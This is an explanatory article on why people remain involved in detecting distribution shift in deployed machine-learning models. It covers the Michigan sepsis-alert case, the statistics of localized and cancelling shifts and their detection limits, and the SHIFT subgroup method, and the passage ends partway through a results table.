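# Why humans still take part in detecting distribution shift: localized shifts, causes and repair

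## What is distribution shift, and why are people said to be needed to detect it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Developers fit such a model to past cases so that it can, for example, estimate a patient's risk from temperature, pulse and blood results. Its estimates are reliable only to the extent that new cases resemble the old ones. When the resemblance weakens, the model gives no error message and continues to produce estimates in the usual format, some of which are wrong. Engineers therefore run automatic detectors, which compare incoming data with earlier data and raise an alarm when the two differ. Much of the literature on these detectors says that people must also take part, for several different kinds of reasons.

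In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model, developed by the software company Epic Systems and used in many American hospitals, that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal, blamed spurious alerts that arose because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the model's alerts across four health systems. Between three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The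 share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Nobody can tell from those counts whether the extra alerts were false. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Sicker patients should set off more alerts. An updated version of the model now runs at hundreds of US hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays, found that the updated model's performance still varied widely between institutions.

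### Types of shift

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y|X) gives the chance of the outcome for a case with those inputs. P(Y) is the overall frequency of the outcome, and P(X|Y) describes what cases with a given outcome look like. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

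*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the hospital admits more older patients, but an 80-year-old with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same readings now imply a different risk of sepsis. Some authors use the term only when P(X) stays the same, but in practice the two often change together, and the term here covers both cases. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same.

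Label shift is the least intuitive of these. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) explains it with pneumonia. A hospital trains a model in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well, so the same symptom implies a different risk. Suppose that 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of people without it do. A patient with a cough then has about a 0.8% chance of pneumonia when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and about a 30% chance when 5% do.

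Lipton and colleagues also point out that a fixed model computes its output from X alone, so a change in the pattern of its outputs proves that P(X) has changed but proves nothing about P(Y|X). In the Michigan case, the 43% rise in alerts is therefore firm evidence that the inputs shifted. The claim that the pandemic also altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis is a clinical judgment, and Finlayson and colleagues give no figures for it.

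Any of these changes can be localized, meaning it affects only one region of the input space or one subgroup, such as patients over 80 at a single clinic.

### How detectors work

Most detectors use a two-sample test. An engineer takes a sample of reference data, usually from the training or validation period, and a sample of current data. The test measures how far apart the samples are and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. When the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, often 0.05, the system raises an alarm.

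*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares several ways to measure the gap. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one numerical feature at a time. It computes the share of cases at or below each value in both samples and takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 70% of last year's patients had a temperature of at most 37.5 degrees and 50% of this week's do, the gap at that point is 0.20. A team that tests many features separately will get false alarms by chance, so it divides the significance threshold by the number of features; with 50 features, 0.05 becomes 0.001. Maximum mean discrepancy treats all features together. It compares the average similarity of pairs within each sample with that of pairs drawn across the two, and these averages should be about equal if the distributions match. A domain classifier is a second model that engineers train on half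 of the data to tell old cases from new ones and then test on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new cases, accuracy reliably above 50% means the samples differ.

A two-sample test returns one verdict on a whole batch. A density ratio gives a score to each case:

r(x) = P_current(x) / P_reference(x)

A type of patient that made up 2% of the reference data and makes up 10% of the current data has a density ratio of 5. Engineers can sort current cases by this ratio and look at the highest ones to see what is new. Estimating the two densities separately is hard when each case has many features, so engineers usually fit the ratio directly or calculate it from a domain classifier's output. If the classifier is trained on equal-sized samples of reference and current data and gives a case a well-calibrated 80% chance of coming from the current data, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

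None of this involves the model's errors, which are what a hospital cares about. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard approach, which uses two-sample tests on features to detect changes in P(X) and on prediction errors to detect changes in P(Y|X). But computing an error requires the true outcome, or label, and labels arrive late or never. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that predicts which customers will leave and may learn the answer a month or a year later. So teams test the inputs and predictions, and hope that these change when the errors do. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Feature drift was among the properties they monitored most often, while only two sources monitored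 concept drift.

Leest and colleagues use the same shop to show how the substitute can fail. The model works from a customer's age and recent page visits. In one event, the shop advertises to young people, its customers become younger, and the model still classifies them correctly. In another, a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's own young customers become dissatisfied and change their browsing, and the model's rule no longer holds. Both events cause feature drift, but only the competitor's campaign requires a new model. Without labels, a detector that compares features has no basis for distinguishing the two alarms.

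### Four tasks, and who might do them

Monitoring requires people or software to detect the shift, locate it in the data, diagnose its cause, and repair the damage.

Detecting a shift means establishing that current data differ from reference data, and locating it means finding which features or subgroup the difference affects. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives an example of why locating a shift can be difficult. Developers use data from patients at many sites to validate a program that screens for diabetic eye disease, but hospitals with poorer imaging equipment then become its main users. The program's average accuracy in validation no longer describes its accuracy in use, and often nobody has recorded the attributes that would identify the affected subgroup.

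Diagnosis is the search for a shift's cause. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes shifts that start in the component where they show up, shifts that come from an upstream system, and shifts that reflect a natural change in the outside world. The type of shift determines which team, if any, should act. Finlayson and colleagues mention routine updates to a hospital's record software that silently redefine a variable, which changes the model's inputs even though the patients have not changed. Repair would then mean correcting the definition. In other cases it may mean retraining or recalibrating the model, restricting its use, or withdrawing it, as Michigan did.

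According to Naveed and colleagues, detection and alerting are now mostly automated, but people still choose what to measure and do most of the investigation after an alarm.

Those people know different things. A data scientist or engineer knows the model and the pipeline, while a domain expert, such as a clinician or a business analyst, knows the field that the data describe. The model's users see its output case by case, and at Michigan it was the nurses who complained. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar split, in which frontline clinicians report predictions that clash with their own judgment and a governance committee tracks accuracy, software changes and patient demographics. In companies, the duty often falls to an on-call engineer who, Leest and colleagues note, may have had little to do with the model or the business it serves.

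### The case for people

Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, put the case for human involvement in one paragraph, at the start of a paper about a visual tool for comparing training images with test images. They grant that automated algorithms can be effective at detecting covariate shift. They then give three reasons why people still have to take part:

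1. People need to detect whether the data distribution has changed enough to affect a deployed system. If the data show bias or shift, people need to know it so that they can take further action.
2. Several localized covariate shifts may be under way at once, each in a different part of the feature space. An algorithm can find these hard to identify, and past work has shown that people are sometimes better than machines at detecting such problem areas.
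3. In the end it often takes a person to work out why the data shifted and to put things right.

The wording is cautious ("can", "sometimes", "often"), and the support is thin. Olson and colleagues cite nothing for the need to know or for the need to diagnose and repair. For the claim about localized shifts, they cite only *Beat the Machine* by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in which people searched for a model's unknown unknowns, the cases it gets wrong with high confidence. That work studies how people find model errors, which Olson and colleagues themselves distinguish from covariate shift a page later, because covariate shift concerns how two data sets differ, regardless of the model's confidence. A model can be confidently wrong about a kind of case that has become neither more nor less common. The user study by Olson and colleagues, with 60 participants, compared versions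 of their tool with one another and did not compare people with an algorithm.

Palmeiro, Malveiro and colleagues (2022), who work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also argue in *Data+Shift* that an automatic signal "is only the beginning" of an investigation. Their detector compares each feature's daily histogram with a reference histogram, then checks whether the difference is large relative to those that arise by chance within the reference period. It cannot explain why the feature shifted. Four data scientists at the company told them that they usually consider seasonality, a change in customer behaviour, or a technical fault, and that the shape of the shift offers a clue, since faults tend to cause sudden changes while behaviour changes gradually. The Data+Shift tool therefore displays the alarms over time and links each feature to the raw fields from which the system computes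 it, so an analyst can trace a shift back towards its origin.

One data scientist, who had helped set the requirements, tried the tool for 45 minutes. He noticed five features in alarm from the first day and suspected a data-quality problem. He estimated that 20 minutes with the tool replaced up to an hour without it, but said he would still have to go through the individual records. This is decent evidence that a good display saves an analyst time. It does not show whether the analyst is indispensable, because Palmeiro and colleagues did not try to automate his part.

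Leest and colleagues start from the two advertising campaigns. If features alone cannot separate a harmless event from a harmful one, someone who knows about the campaigns has to. The right response also depends on facts about the event, since a recurring change may call for an earlier version of the model and a brief one may not justify retraining. They propose that engineers interview experts in advance, so that no expert has to monitor the model. The engineers store each foreseeable event as a scenario, with a statistical model of how it would move the features. For example, an expert who is fairly sure that a youth campaign would bring the average customer age to 18 enters a normal distribution with mean 18 and spread 1. After an alarm, the system ranks the scenarios by how much better each fits the new data than the training data's pattern does. It then shows the ranking to the engineer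 on call or, if the top scenario scores above a set threshold, triggers the response stored with it. Leest and colleagues had tried the matching only on simulated scenarios.

### Three meanings of "needed"

"Humans are needed" can mean that people do the task better than a program that has the same data. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call this difference capability asymmetry. People can learn a task from a few examples, while software detects small variations in large volumes of data. Olson and colleagues make this kind of claim about localized shifts. Experiments can test the claim, and a better algorithm could make it untrue.

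It can also mean that people have information the system lacks, which Hemmer and colleagues call information asymmetry. They created it deliberately in one experiment, where a model priced houses from a table of figures while participants could also see a photograph. In monitoring, the missing information might be that a rival has launched a campaign or that the hospital has cancelled its elective operations. Practitioners in the focus groups of *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) turn to analysts for this kind of knowledge. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) reports that it tends to be found in chat threads, outdated documents and the memories of individual engineers. On this reading, the monitor lacks a fact, which either a person or the stored scenarios of Expert Monitoring could supply.

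It can also mean that people have the authority to decide. The legal paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists correcting errors as only one of the roles a human may fill in an automated process. Others concern justification, dignity and accountability. A hospital may want a committee to answer for switching off a sepsis alarm even if a program could have made the same choice, and a better algorithm or more data would not remove that reason for involving people.

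Olson and colleagues' other two reasons mix these meanings. Judging whether a change is large enough to matter requires knowing its consequences, and taking "further actions" requires authority. They put finding the cause and fixing the problem in a single sentence, but different people may have to do each. For example, the nurse who knows why the patients have changed usually has no power to turn the model off.

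## Why can a shift in one part of the data escape a detector?

Most detectors compare whole batches of data, so if a shift affects only a few cases, random variation in the others can hide it. This is a statistical reason to believe Olson and colleagues' claim that algorithms can find localized shifts hard to identify, though they offered little evidence for it.

### Dilution

Suppose a hospital compares two windows of n records each, one from the reference period and one current. In a fraction ε of the cases, one reading, say temperature, rises by δ standard deviations, and the other cases stay as they were. The overall mean then rises by only εδ. The difference between two means of n records has a standard error of √(2/n), so a global test, which compares the overall means, has an expected z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of

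z_global = εδ √(n/2)

A test restricted to the right subgroup has only εn records per window, but the mean of those records moves by the full δ:

z_subgroup = δ √(εn/2)

To reach a given z-score, the global test needs windows of order 1/(ε²δ²) records. The subgroup test needs windows of order 1/(εδ²), which is smaller by a factor of 1/ε.

If a detector compares the means of two windows of 10,000 records each, and a subgroup that makes up 2% of the records shifts by 0.4 standard deviations, the overall mean moves by 0.008 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.014, so z is about 0.57, and chance alone produces a z-score at least that far from zero more than half the time. Within the subgroup, which has 200 records in each window, the mean moves by 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1. That gives a z of 4.0, and chance produces a z-score at least that far from zero about once in 16,000 comparisons.

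Designers of clinical trials face the same problem when a cancer drug works only in patients whose tumours carry a certain marker. Jiang, Freidlin and Simon (2007), in *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design*, warn that trials open to all patients can miss effective drugs because the overall effect is too dilute. If a proportion γ of patients carry the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, an open trial needs about 1/γ² times as many participants as a trial of carriers only, according to Simon (2014), in *Biomarker based clinical trial design*. With a quarter of patients carrying the marker, that is 16 times as many. (The ratio is 1/γ² and not 1/γ because Simon leaves the non-carriers out of the smaller trial's count.)

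Detectors that compare more than means also lose power when only part of the data shifts. Rabanser and colleagues applied several kinds of alteration to images in batches of 1,000. Their best detector raised an alarm in 54% of trials when 10% of the images were altered, 72% when half were, and 84% when all were. They suggest that outlier detection, which looks for individual cases unlike the reference data, might work better when only 10% are altered.

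Outlier detection works only if the affected cases are individually unusual, and often they are not. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts in which a subgroup already present among the reference patients became more common, so every new retinal image resembled some of the old ones. When the mix of men and women changed, only a domain classifier detected the shift, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so in 79% of trials. When the new images were of worse quality than any in the reference data, 150 images from each data set were enough to detect the shift. People can't see a patient's sex in a retinal image, but a hospital that records it could find the same shift by counting its male and female patients.

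### The price of searching

The subgroup test in the worked example assumes that someone knows which subgroup to test. Without that knowledge, software can try many candidates. A table with 50 features, each divided into four ranges, contains about 1.25 million subgroups defined by three conditions, such as patients over 80 who arrived at night at the northern clinic.

At the usual 5% level, 50,000 of every million subgroups would set off an alarm by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which teams also use when they test many features, reduces these false alarms by raising the z-score that each subgroup must reach. The table shows the effect on the example, and its last column gives the window size each approach would need to detect the shift 80% of the time.

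| What the detector tests | z needed | Expected z | Chance of detection with 10,000 records per window | Records per window for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.96 | 0.57 | 9% | 245,000 |
| The right subgroup, named in advance | 1.96 | 4.0 | 98% | 4,900 |
| A list of 300 subgroups that includes the right one | 3.76 | 4.0 | 59% | 13,300 |
| A million subgroups that include the right one | 5.45 | 4.0 | 7% | 24,800 |

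With 10,000 records, the scan of a million subgroups does slightly worse than the global test. But the z-score it needs grows very slowly with the number of candidates, roughly as the square root of the logarithm. The full scan therefore needs about five times as much data as the test of one named subgroup, while the global test needs fifty times as much. An online shop with millions of customers has enough data to search without knowing which subgroup to test, but a hospital often doesn't.

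The Bonferroni figures are also somewhat pessimistic. Many candidate subgroups overlap, so their tests partly repeat one another, and a correction that accounted for this would be milder. Rabanser and colleagues note that milder corrections usually require assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. Some algorithms, such as the one in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), are built to search for badly affected subgroups.

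Knowing where to look makes a shift easier to detect. If a clinician can narrow the candidate groups to 20, the required z-score falls to about 3.0 and the chance of detection rises to 84%. This knowledge can be approximate. If the clinician names a single group that contains the whole affected group and is twice as large, the average shift in it is only 0.2, but the expected z-score is still 2.8 and the test detects the shift about 81% of the time.

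The clinician has to name the subgroup before looking at the data, though. An analyst who scrolls through charts, picks the subgroup that has changed most and then tests it against 1.96 has in effect tested every subgroup on the charts. With 300 independent subgroups and no shift anywhere, about 15 would exceed that threshold by chance, so the analyst would almost always find something to report. For the same reason, Simon rejects "post-hoc data dredging subset analysis" in trials and asks for an analysis plan fixed in advance. Monitoring teams can avoid this problem more easily than trialists can, because new data keep arriving. They can use this week's records to choose a subgroup and next week's to test it.

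Subgroups that someone can name in advance can be stored in a list, much as Leest and colleagues proposed to store experts' scenarios. Once the clinician has listed the 20 groups, a program can test them every night without further help. Someone has to write the list and keep it current, but nobody has to watch the data. The program can still miss a shift in a subgroup that nobody thought to list.

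Simulations by Li, Zhang and Tuo (2026), in *Statistical Validation of Computer Models*, show a similar but smaller advantage for local tests. They study how to check computer models against physical measurements, so a "shift" here is a gap between prediction and reality. They placed a gap in one quadrant of a square input space, drew 200 observations, and compared a single test of the whole square with Bonferroni-corrected tests of each quadrant. They repeated this 1,000 times at each of two gap sizes. The global test detected the smaller gap in 23% of runs, and the test of the affected quadrant detected it in 35%. When the gap was twice as large, the rates were 77% and 95%.

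The gain was modest, as the dilution argument predicts when the affected region is a quarter of the space instead of a fiftieth. With the larger gap, the local tests also wrongly flagged at least one of the three sound quadrants in 9% of runs, because the method smooths its estimates across the boundaries. Li and colleagues advise using physical knowledge of the system to choose the regions before examining the data. They also recommend running both kinds of test, each at half the usual significance level, to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

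### Shifts that cancel

Two opposite shifts can leave an average unchanged. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.4 standard deviations in one 2% subgroup and fall by 0.4 in another of the same size. The overall mean stays the same, so a test that compares means can't detect the change, however much data is collected. A test of the variance could in principle detect it, because the readings become more spread out. But the variance rises by only 0.64%, which gives a z-score of about 0.3 with 10,000 records per window.

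Some shifts don't change the distribution of any single feature. Imagine that a software update swaps the codes of two equally large clinics, one of which treats much older patients. The hospital's distribution of ages stays the same, and so does the number of patients under each code. A detector that tests one feature at a time will find nothing at any sample size, because only the combination of age and clinic code has changed. A domain classifier that uses both features could detect the swap, as could a comparison of ages under each clinic code before and after the update.

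Measures of accuracy can hide opposite changes in the same way. A model may improve for younger patients and get worse for older ones while its average accuracy stays the same. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, warns that stable aggregate figures can conceal drift within vulnerable groups. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a test on the joint distribution of the model's inputs and a marker of whether each prediction was correct. This test can detect when errors move from one kind of patient to another, even if the total number of errors stays the same, but it needs labels. The paper describes finding the responsible subgroup as an open problem and proposes using clinical considerations to set the smallest subgroup worth looking for.

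Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but a global test does not have to rely on averages. Li and colleagues re-examined a standard turbulence problem in which two streams of gas flow past each other at different speeds. The computer model predicts values that are too low in one range of speeds and too high in the next. With 32 physical measurements, an older test found no significant discrepancy (p = 0.165 in one version and 0.29 in another). Their own global test, which also checks for wave-like patterns in the errors, found one (p = 0.0028). They then tested six speed ranges separately and found the discrepancy in four. The other two ranges held only two measurements each, far too few to show that the model is accurate there.

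### Too many features

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the test based on the similarity of pairs of records, does not suffer from cancellation. With a suitable measure of similarity, its true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But detecting a localized shift can require a great deal of data when there are many features.

MMD's measure of similarity usually depends on the distance between two records. If each of d independent features has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two records averages 2d. If one feature then shifts by one standard deviation between the windows, the average squared distance between records from different windows becomes 2d + 1. With a single feature, the average rises from 2 to 3, but with 1,000 features it rises only from 2,000 to 2,001, while the squared distances of individual pairs typically vary by about 90. The unaffected features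 dilute the shift, as the unaffected patients did in the earlier example.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, ran essentially this experiment. They shifted the mean of one feature, added more and more features that did not change, and found that MMD's power fell for every setting of the similarity measure they tried. Many researchers had believed the opposite, partly because some earlier simulations had shifted every feature at once, which made the total difference grow with the number of features and the task easier, and partly because the error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of features. Reddi and colleagues point out that accurate estimation does not guarantee a powerful test. If MMD itself shrinks towards zero while the error stays the same size, the shift becomes harder to detect.

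Later theoretical results are more favorable, but the problem remains. In *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Gao and Shao (2021) devised a rescaled version of the test and proved that it can detect differences when the number of features is moderately high. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) showed that the kinds of difference a kernel test can detect depend on how the sample size grows relative to the number of features.

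Engineers often compress the data before testing it. The best detector that Rabanser and colleagues tried used only the image classifier's class probabilities instead of thousands of pixel values. They acknowledge that compression can remove a shift entirely, because many different inputs lead to the same output, but they expect this to be rare unless someone engineers it. Another option is a domain classifier, which can learn to ignore features that have not changed. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a domain classifier detected a change in the mix of image quality in 98% of trials with 500 test images. A kernel test with a trained similarity measure detected it in 42% at the same image resolution.

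### Shifts that no test can detect

A better test could overcome some of these failures, but some shifts are too faint or too rare for any test to detect. The statistician Yuri Ingster worked out the limit of detection for rare effects, and *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) presents a practical test that reaches it.

In their model, each of n cases has a z-score. Either all the scores come from a standard normal distribution, or a small fraction ε of them come from a normal distribution with a higher mean, μ. Nobody knows which cases these would be. Write

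ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n)

so that a larger β means a rarer effect and a larger r means a stronger one. The detection boundary is then

r = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

When r is above the boundary and n is large, a good test makes almost no errors. When r is below it, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to almost 1 for every possible test, so no test does much better than guessing without the data. The formula implies that if 40 cases out of 10,000 are affected, they must shift by about 1.4 standard deviations to be detectable. If only 10 are affected, they must shift by about 2.1. The theory concerns very large samples, so these figures are only a rough guide.

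The test that Donoho and Jin devised, higher criticism, takes its name from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels α and keeps the largest standardized excess:

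HC = max over α of √n × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Higher criticism can respond to a surplus of moderately unusual cases, even if none would be convincing alone. A Bonferroni test uses only the most extreme case, so it needs a stronger effect than higher criticism does whenever β is below 3/4. However, higher criticism doesn't identify which cases caused an alarm.

The 2% subgroup in the worked example is too common for this boundary to apply, since 200 cases in 10,000 give a β of about 0.42. For effects that common, *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) shows that detection against a known reference distribution in effect requires ε × δ × √n to be large. The same product determines the power of a test on the overall mean, so the global test did poorly mainly because the shift is hard to detect from the temperatures alone.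 If the hospital knew the reference distribution exactly, the expected z-score for the mean would be 0.80, and the best possible test of the temperatures alone, designed with full knowledge of ε and δ, would reach about 0.83.

A person who studied the same column of temperatures would face the same limit. Detection becomes easy only when it's known which patients belong to the subgroup, so a person's advantage on a shift like this one would have to come from having that information. If a column in the hospital's database identifies the subgroup, software has the information too and only has to search for it. Otherwise, a nurse who knows which patients came from a newly opened care home has information that can't be recovered from the table.

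Monitoring teams also have to estimate the reference distribution from a sample, which makes detection harder. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapted the test to two tables of counts, such as the numbers of patients with each symptom in two periods. A few unknown categories may become more or less common. The test computes a p-value for each category before combining them, so a rise in one category does not cancel a fall in another. If every category has plenty of cases, the boundary for r is exactly twice as high as with a known reference, so the shift must be about 1.4 times as large to be detected.

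These limits do not require normally distributed data. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the boundary for a much wider class of distributions and shows that higher criticism still attains it under mild conditions. Most monitoring data have several features per case, and for such data *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) says it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to do as well.

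### Subgroups with too few cases

A team may know which subgroups to examine but have too few cases in them to detect a shift. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an audit for clinical risk models and tested it on synthetic patients so that they knew which disparities existed. The audit looks for gaps between groups of patients, such as those with different insurance, in the rate at which a model catches true cases or raises false alarms. A shift detector instead compares a group with its own past, but the two tasks need similar numbers of patients.

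Roy and colleagues estimated that detecting a gap of five percentage points 80% of the time takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. All 78 groups in their test data were smaller than that. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In their simulation, a group of 500 would give only a 9% chance of detecting that gap.

The figure of 8,000 is not very reliable. The paper's own simulation gives a 73% chance of detection with 8,000 patients and 88% with 12,000, while an approximation printed beside it implies that 1,000 would be enough. The paper's formula for individual groups requires about 1,300 patients who have the disease, because only they count towards the rate of true cases caught. At the disease rates in the synthetic data, that means between 3,500 and 7,800 patients per group. The median group is far smaller than any of these sample sizes.

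An audit of groups this small can easily miss a real disparity because it has too little data. Differences by age averaged 11 percentage points in the synthetic data and were not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the audit could reliably have detected only age gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every result, so that readers can tell a finding of no disparity from a lack of data.

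A shift can also be missed because the affected subgroup is small. If the subgroup in the worked example had 30 patients per window instead of 200, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations would give an expected z-score of only 1.5. Even a hospital that had named the right subgroup in advance would miss the shift about two times in three.

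## How well do algorithms find where a shift lies?

Olson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that localized shifts can be hard for algorithms to identify. Researchers have since built several methods for this task, which usually beat detectors that compare whole batches. In one benchmark, software found a group that made up 0.5% of the records. But in most of the successes with small groups, the researchers had planted the shifts themselves. People also had to make several choices before each search and interpret the results.

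### Testing all subgroups at once

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes SHIFT, the most complete of these methods. It compares a model's errors in two labelled data sets, such as patients from two hospitals or two years, and tests whether the model's performance has declined for any sizeable subgroup.

Suppose a model was wrong for 10% of the patients in some subgroup last year and is wrong for 18% this year. The rise may come from covariate shift, if the subgroup now contains more of the patients who were always hard to predict, or from concept drift (which the paper calls outcome shift). To separate the two, SHIFT estimates how often the model would have been wrong for this year's patients if outcomes still depended on the inputs as they did last year. If the estimate is 13%, covariate shift accounts for 3 of the 8 percentage points and concept drift for the other 5.

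In symbols, let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error on cases with inputs x under the old relation, and Z₁(x) its expected error under the new one. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the reference and current cases. For a subgroup A,

change in error = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A]

The part in round brackets is due to covariate shift and the last term to concept drift. For each part, SHIFT tests a separate null hypothesis that the part is at most τ in every subgroup that makes up more than a fraction ε of both data sets. With ε at 5% and τ at 2 percentage points, rejecting the hypothesis for concept drift means that concept drift has lowered accuracy by more than 2 points in at least one subgroup that makes up more than 5% of both data sets.

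The number of possible subgroups is unlimited, so SHIFT cannot test them one by one. Instead, it trains models of Z₀ and Z₁ on one part of the data and uses them to propose a single subgroup. For concept drift, this subgroup consists of all the cases whose estimated error has risen by more than τ. SHIFT then tests the subgroup on the remaining records. It needs no correction for multiple testing because it tests only one subgroup, on records that weren't used to choose it. However, the records used in the search can't be used in the test, and the test can miss a real problem if the subgroup is poorly chosen.

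To propose a group affected by covariate shift, SHIFT looks for one that combines error-prone cases that have become more common with easy cases that have become rarer, because average error rises most in such a group. The group may not resemble any that a clinician would name, so the researchers then fit short rules to it, of the form "X₁ above 0 and X₂ below 1", that people can read.

If SHIFT finds an affected subgroup, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate set of variables, it estimates how the errors would have changed if only those variables had shifted. It then tests whether this accounts for the whole change, to within τ, in every subgroup. The null hypothesis is that the explanation is good enough, so SHIFT flags the variables whose explanation it fails to reject. With enough data, SHIFT is unlikely to miss the true explanation, if someone has included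 it among the candidates. With little data, it can rule out few explanations and may flag many variables. The paper leaves it to a human expert to verify which of the flagged variables are the real cause.

### Results on simulated data

The researchers planted a shift in a subgroup that held 7.8% of the records, defined by extreme values of one of ten variables. In one version, they changed how the outcome depended on that variable, which lowered the model's overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. SHIFT detected the shift in 56% of simulations. KCI, a kernel test of whether errors differ between the data sets for cases with the same inputs, detected it in 26%, and maximum mean discrepancy in 6%. When they instead changed the distribution of the variable itself, SHIFT detected the shift in 94% of simulations, maximum mean discrepancy in 46%, and KCI in none.

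According to the paper, these are rates over 25 data sets, but 26% of 25 would be six and a half detections. The rates and their intervals fit 50 data sets. The main text also gives a sample size of 8,000 records, while an appendix gives 2,000, chosen because the kernel tests were slow. With 2,000 records, the affected subgroup had about 156 members. For a group of that size, SHIFT clearly did better than the global tests but still missed the concept drift nearly half the time.

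Identifying the affected subgroup was harder than detecting that one existed. SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with an accuracy of 73.7% for the concept drift and 41.9% for the covariate shift, but the paper does not define accuracy here. If it is the share of affected records that SHIFT included, SHIFT missed more than half of them under the covariate shift. If it is the share of all records that SHIFT classified correctly, assigning no records to the subgroup would have scored about 92%. On either reading, SHIFT identified the records affected by the covariate shift poorly, although it detected the shift itself very well.

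The second stage did well in two further simulations, with 8,000 records in each data set. In the first simulation, one variable's effect on the outcome weakened a lot and another's weakened slightly. SHIFT flagged only the first variable. A standard regression flagged both, which was correct but did not account for the tolerance. In the second simulation, the distributions of two variables changed, but one of them had almost no effect on the outcome. Three tests for shifted features flagged both variables, while SHIFT flagged only the one whose shift had reduced the model's accuracy.

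### Two case studies

In a test on real data, the researchers trained a neural network on census records from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. About 20% of the people in the Nebraska data had such insurance, compared with about 40% in Louisiana. The network's accuracy fell by 13.7 points. SHIFT found both types of shift. The subgroup it proposed for concept drift contained 50.6% of the Louisiana records, and accuracy in that subgroup fell by 19.4 points. The researchers had sorted the 34 variables into five categories, and SHIFT flagged the demographic variables as a possible explanation.

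They then compared three ways to repair the model. A general update retrained it on all the variables and changed the predictions for everyone. An employment update also applied to everyone but used only the employment-related variables, which an earlier method had flagged. A targeted update used the original prediction and the demographic variables to change predictions only inside the flagged subgroup. The table shows AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random person with public insurance above a random person without it. Guessing would score 50, and brackets show 95% intervals.

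| Model | Everyone | Subgroup hurt by the shift | Subgroup hurt by the general update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | not reported |
| General update | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Employment update | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) | not reported |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

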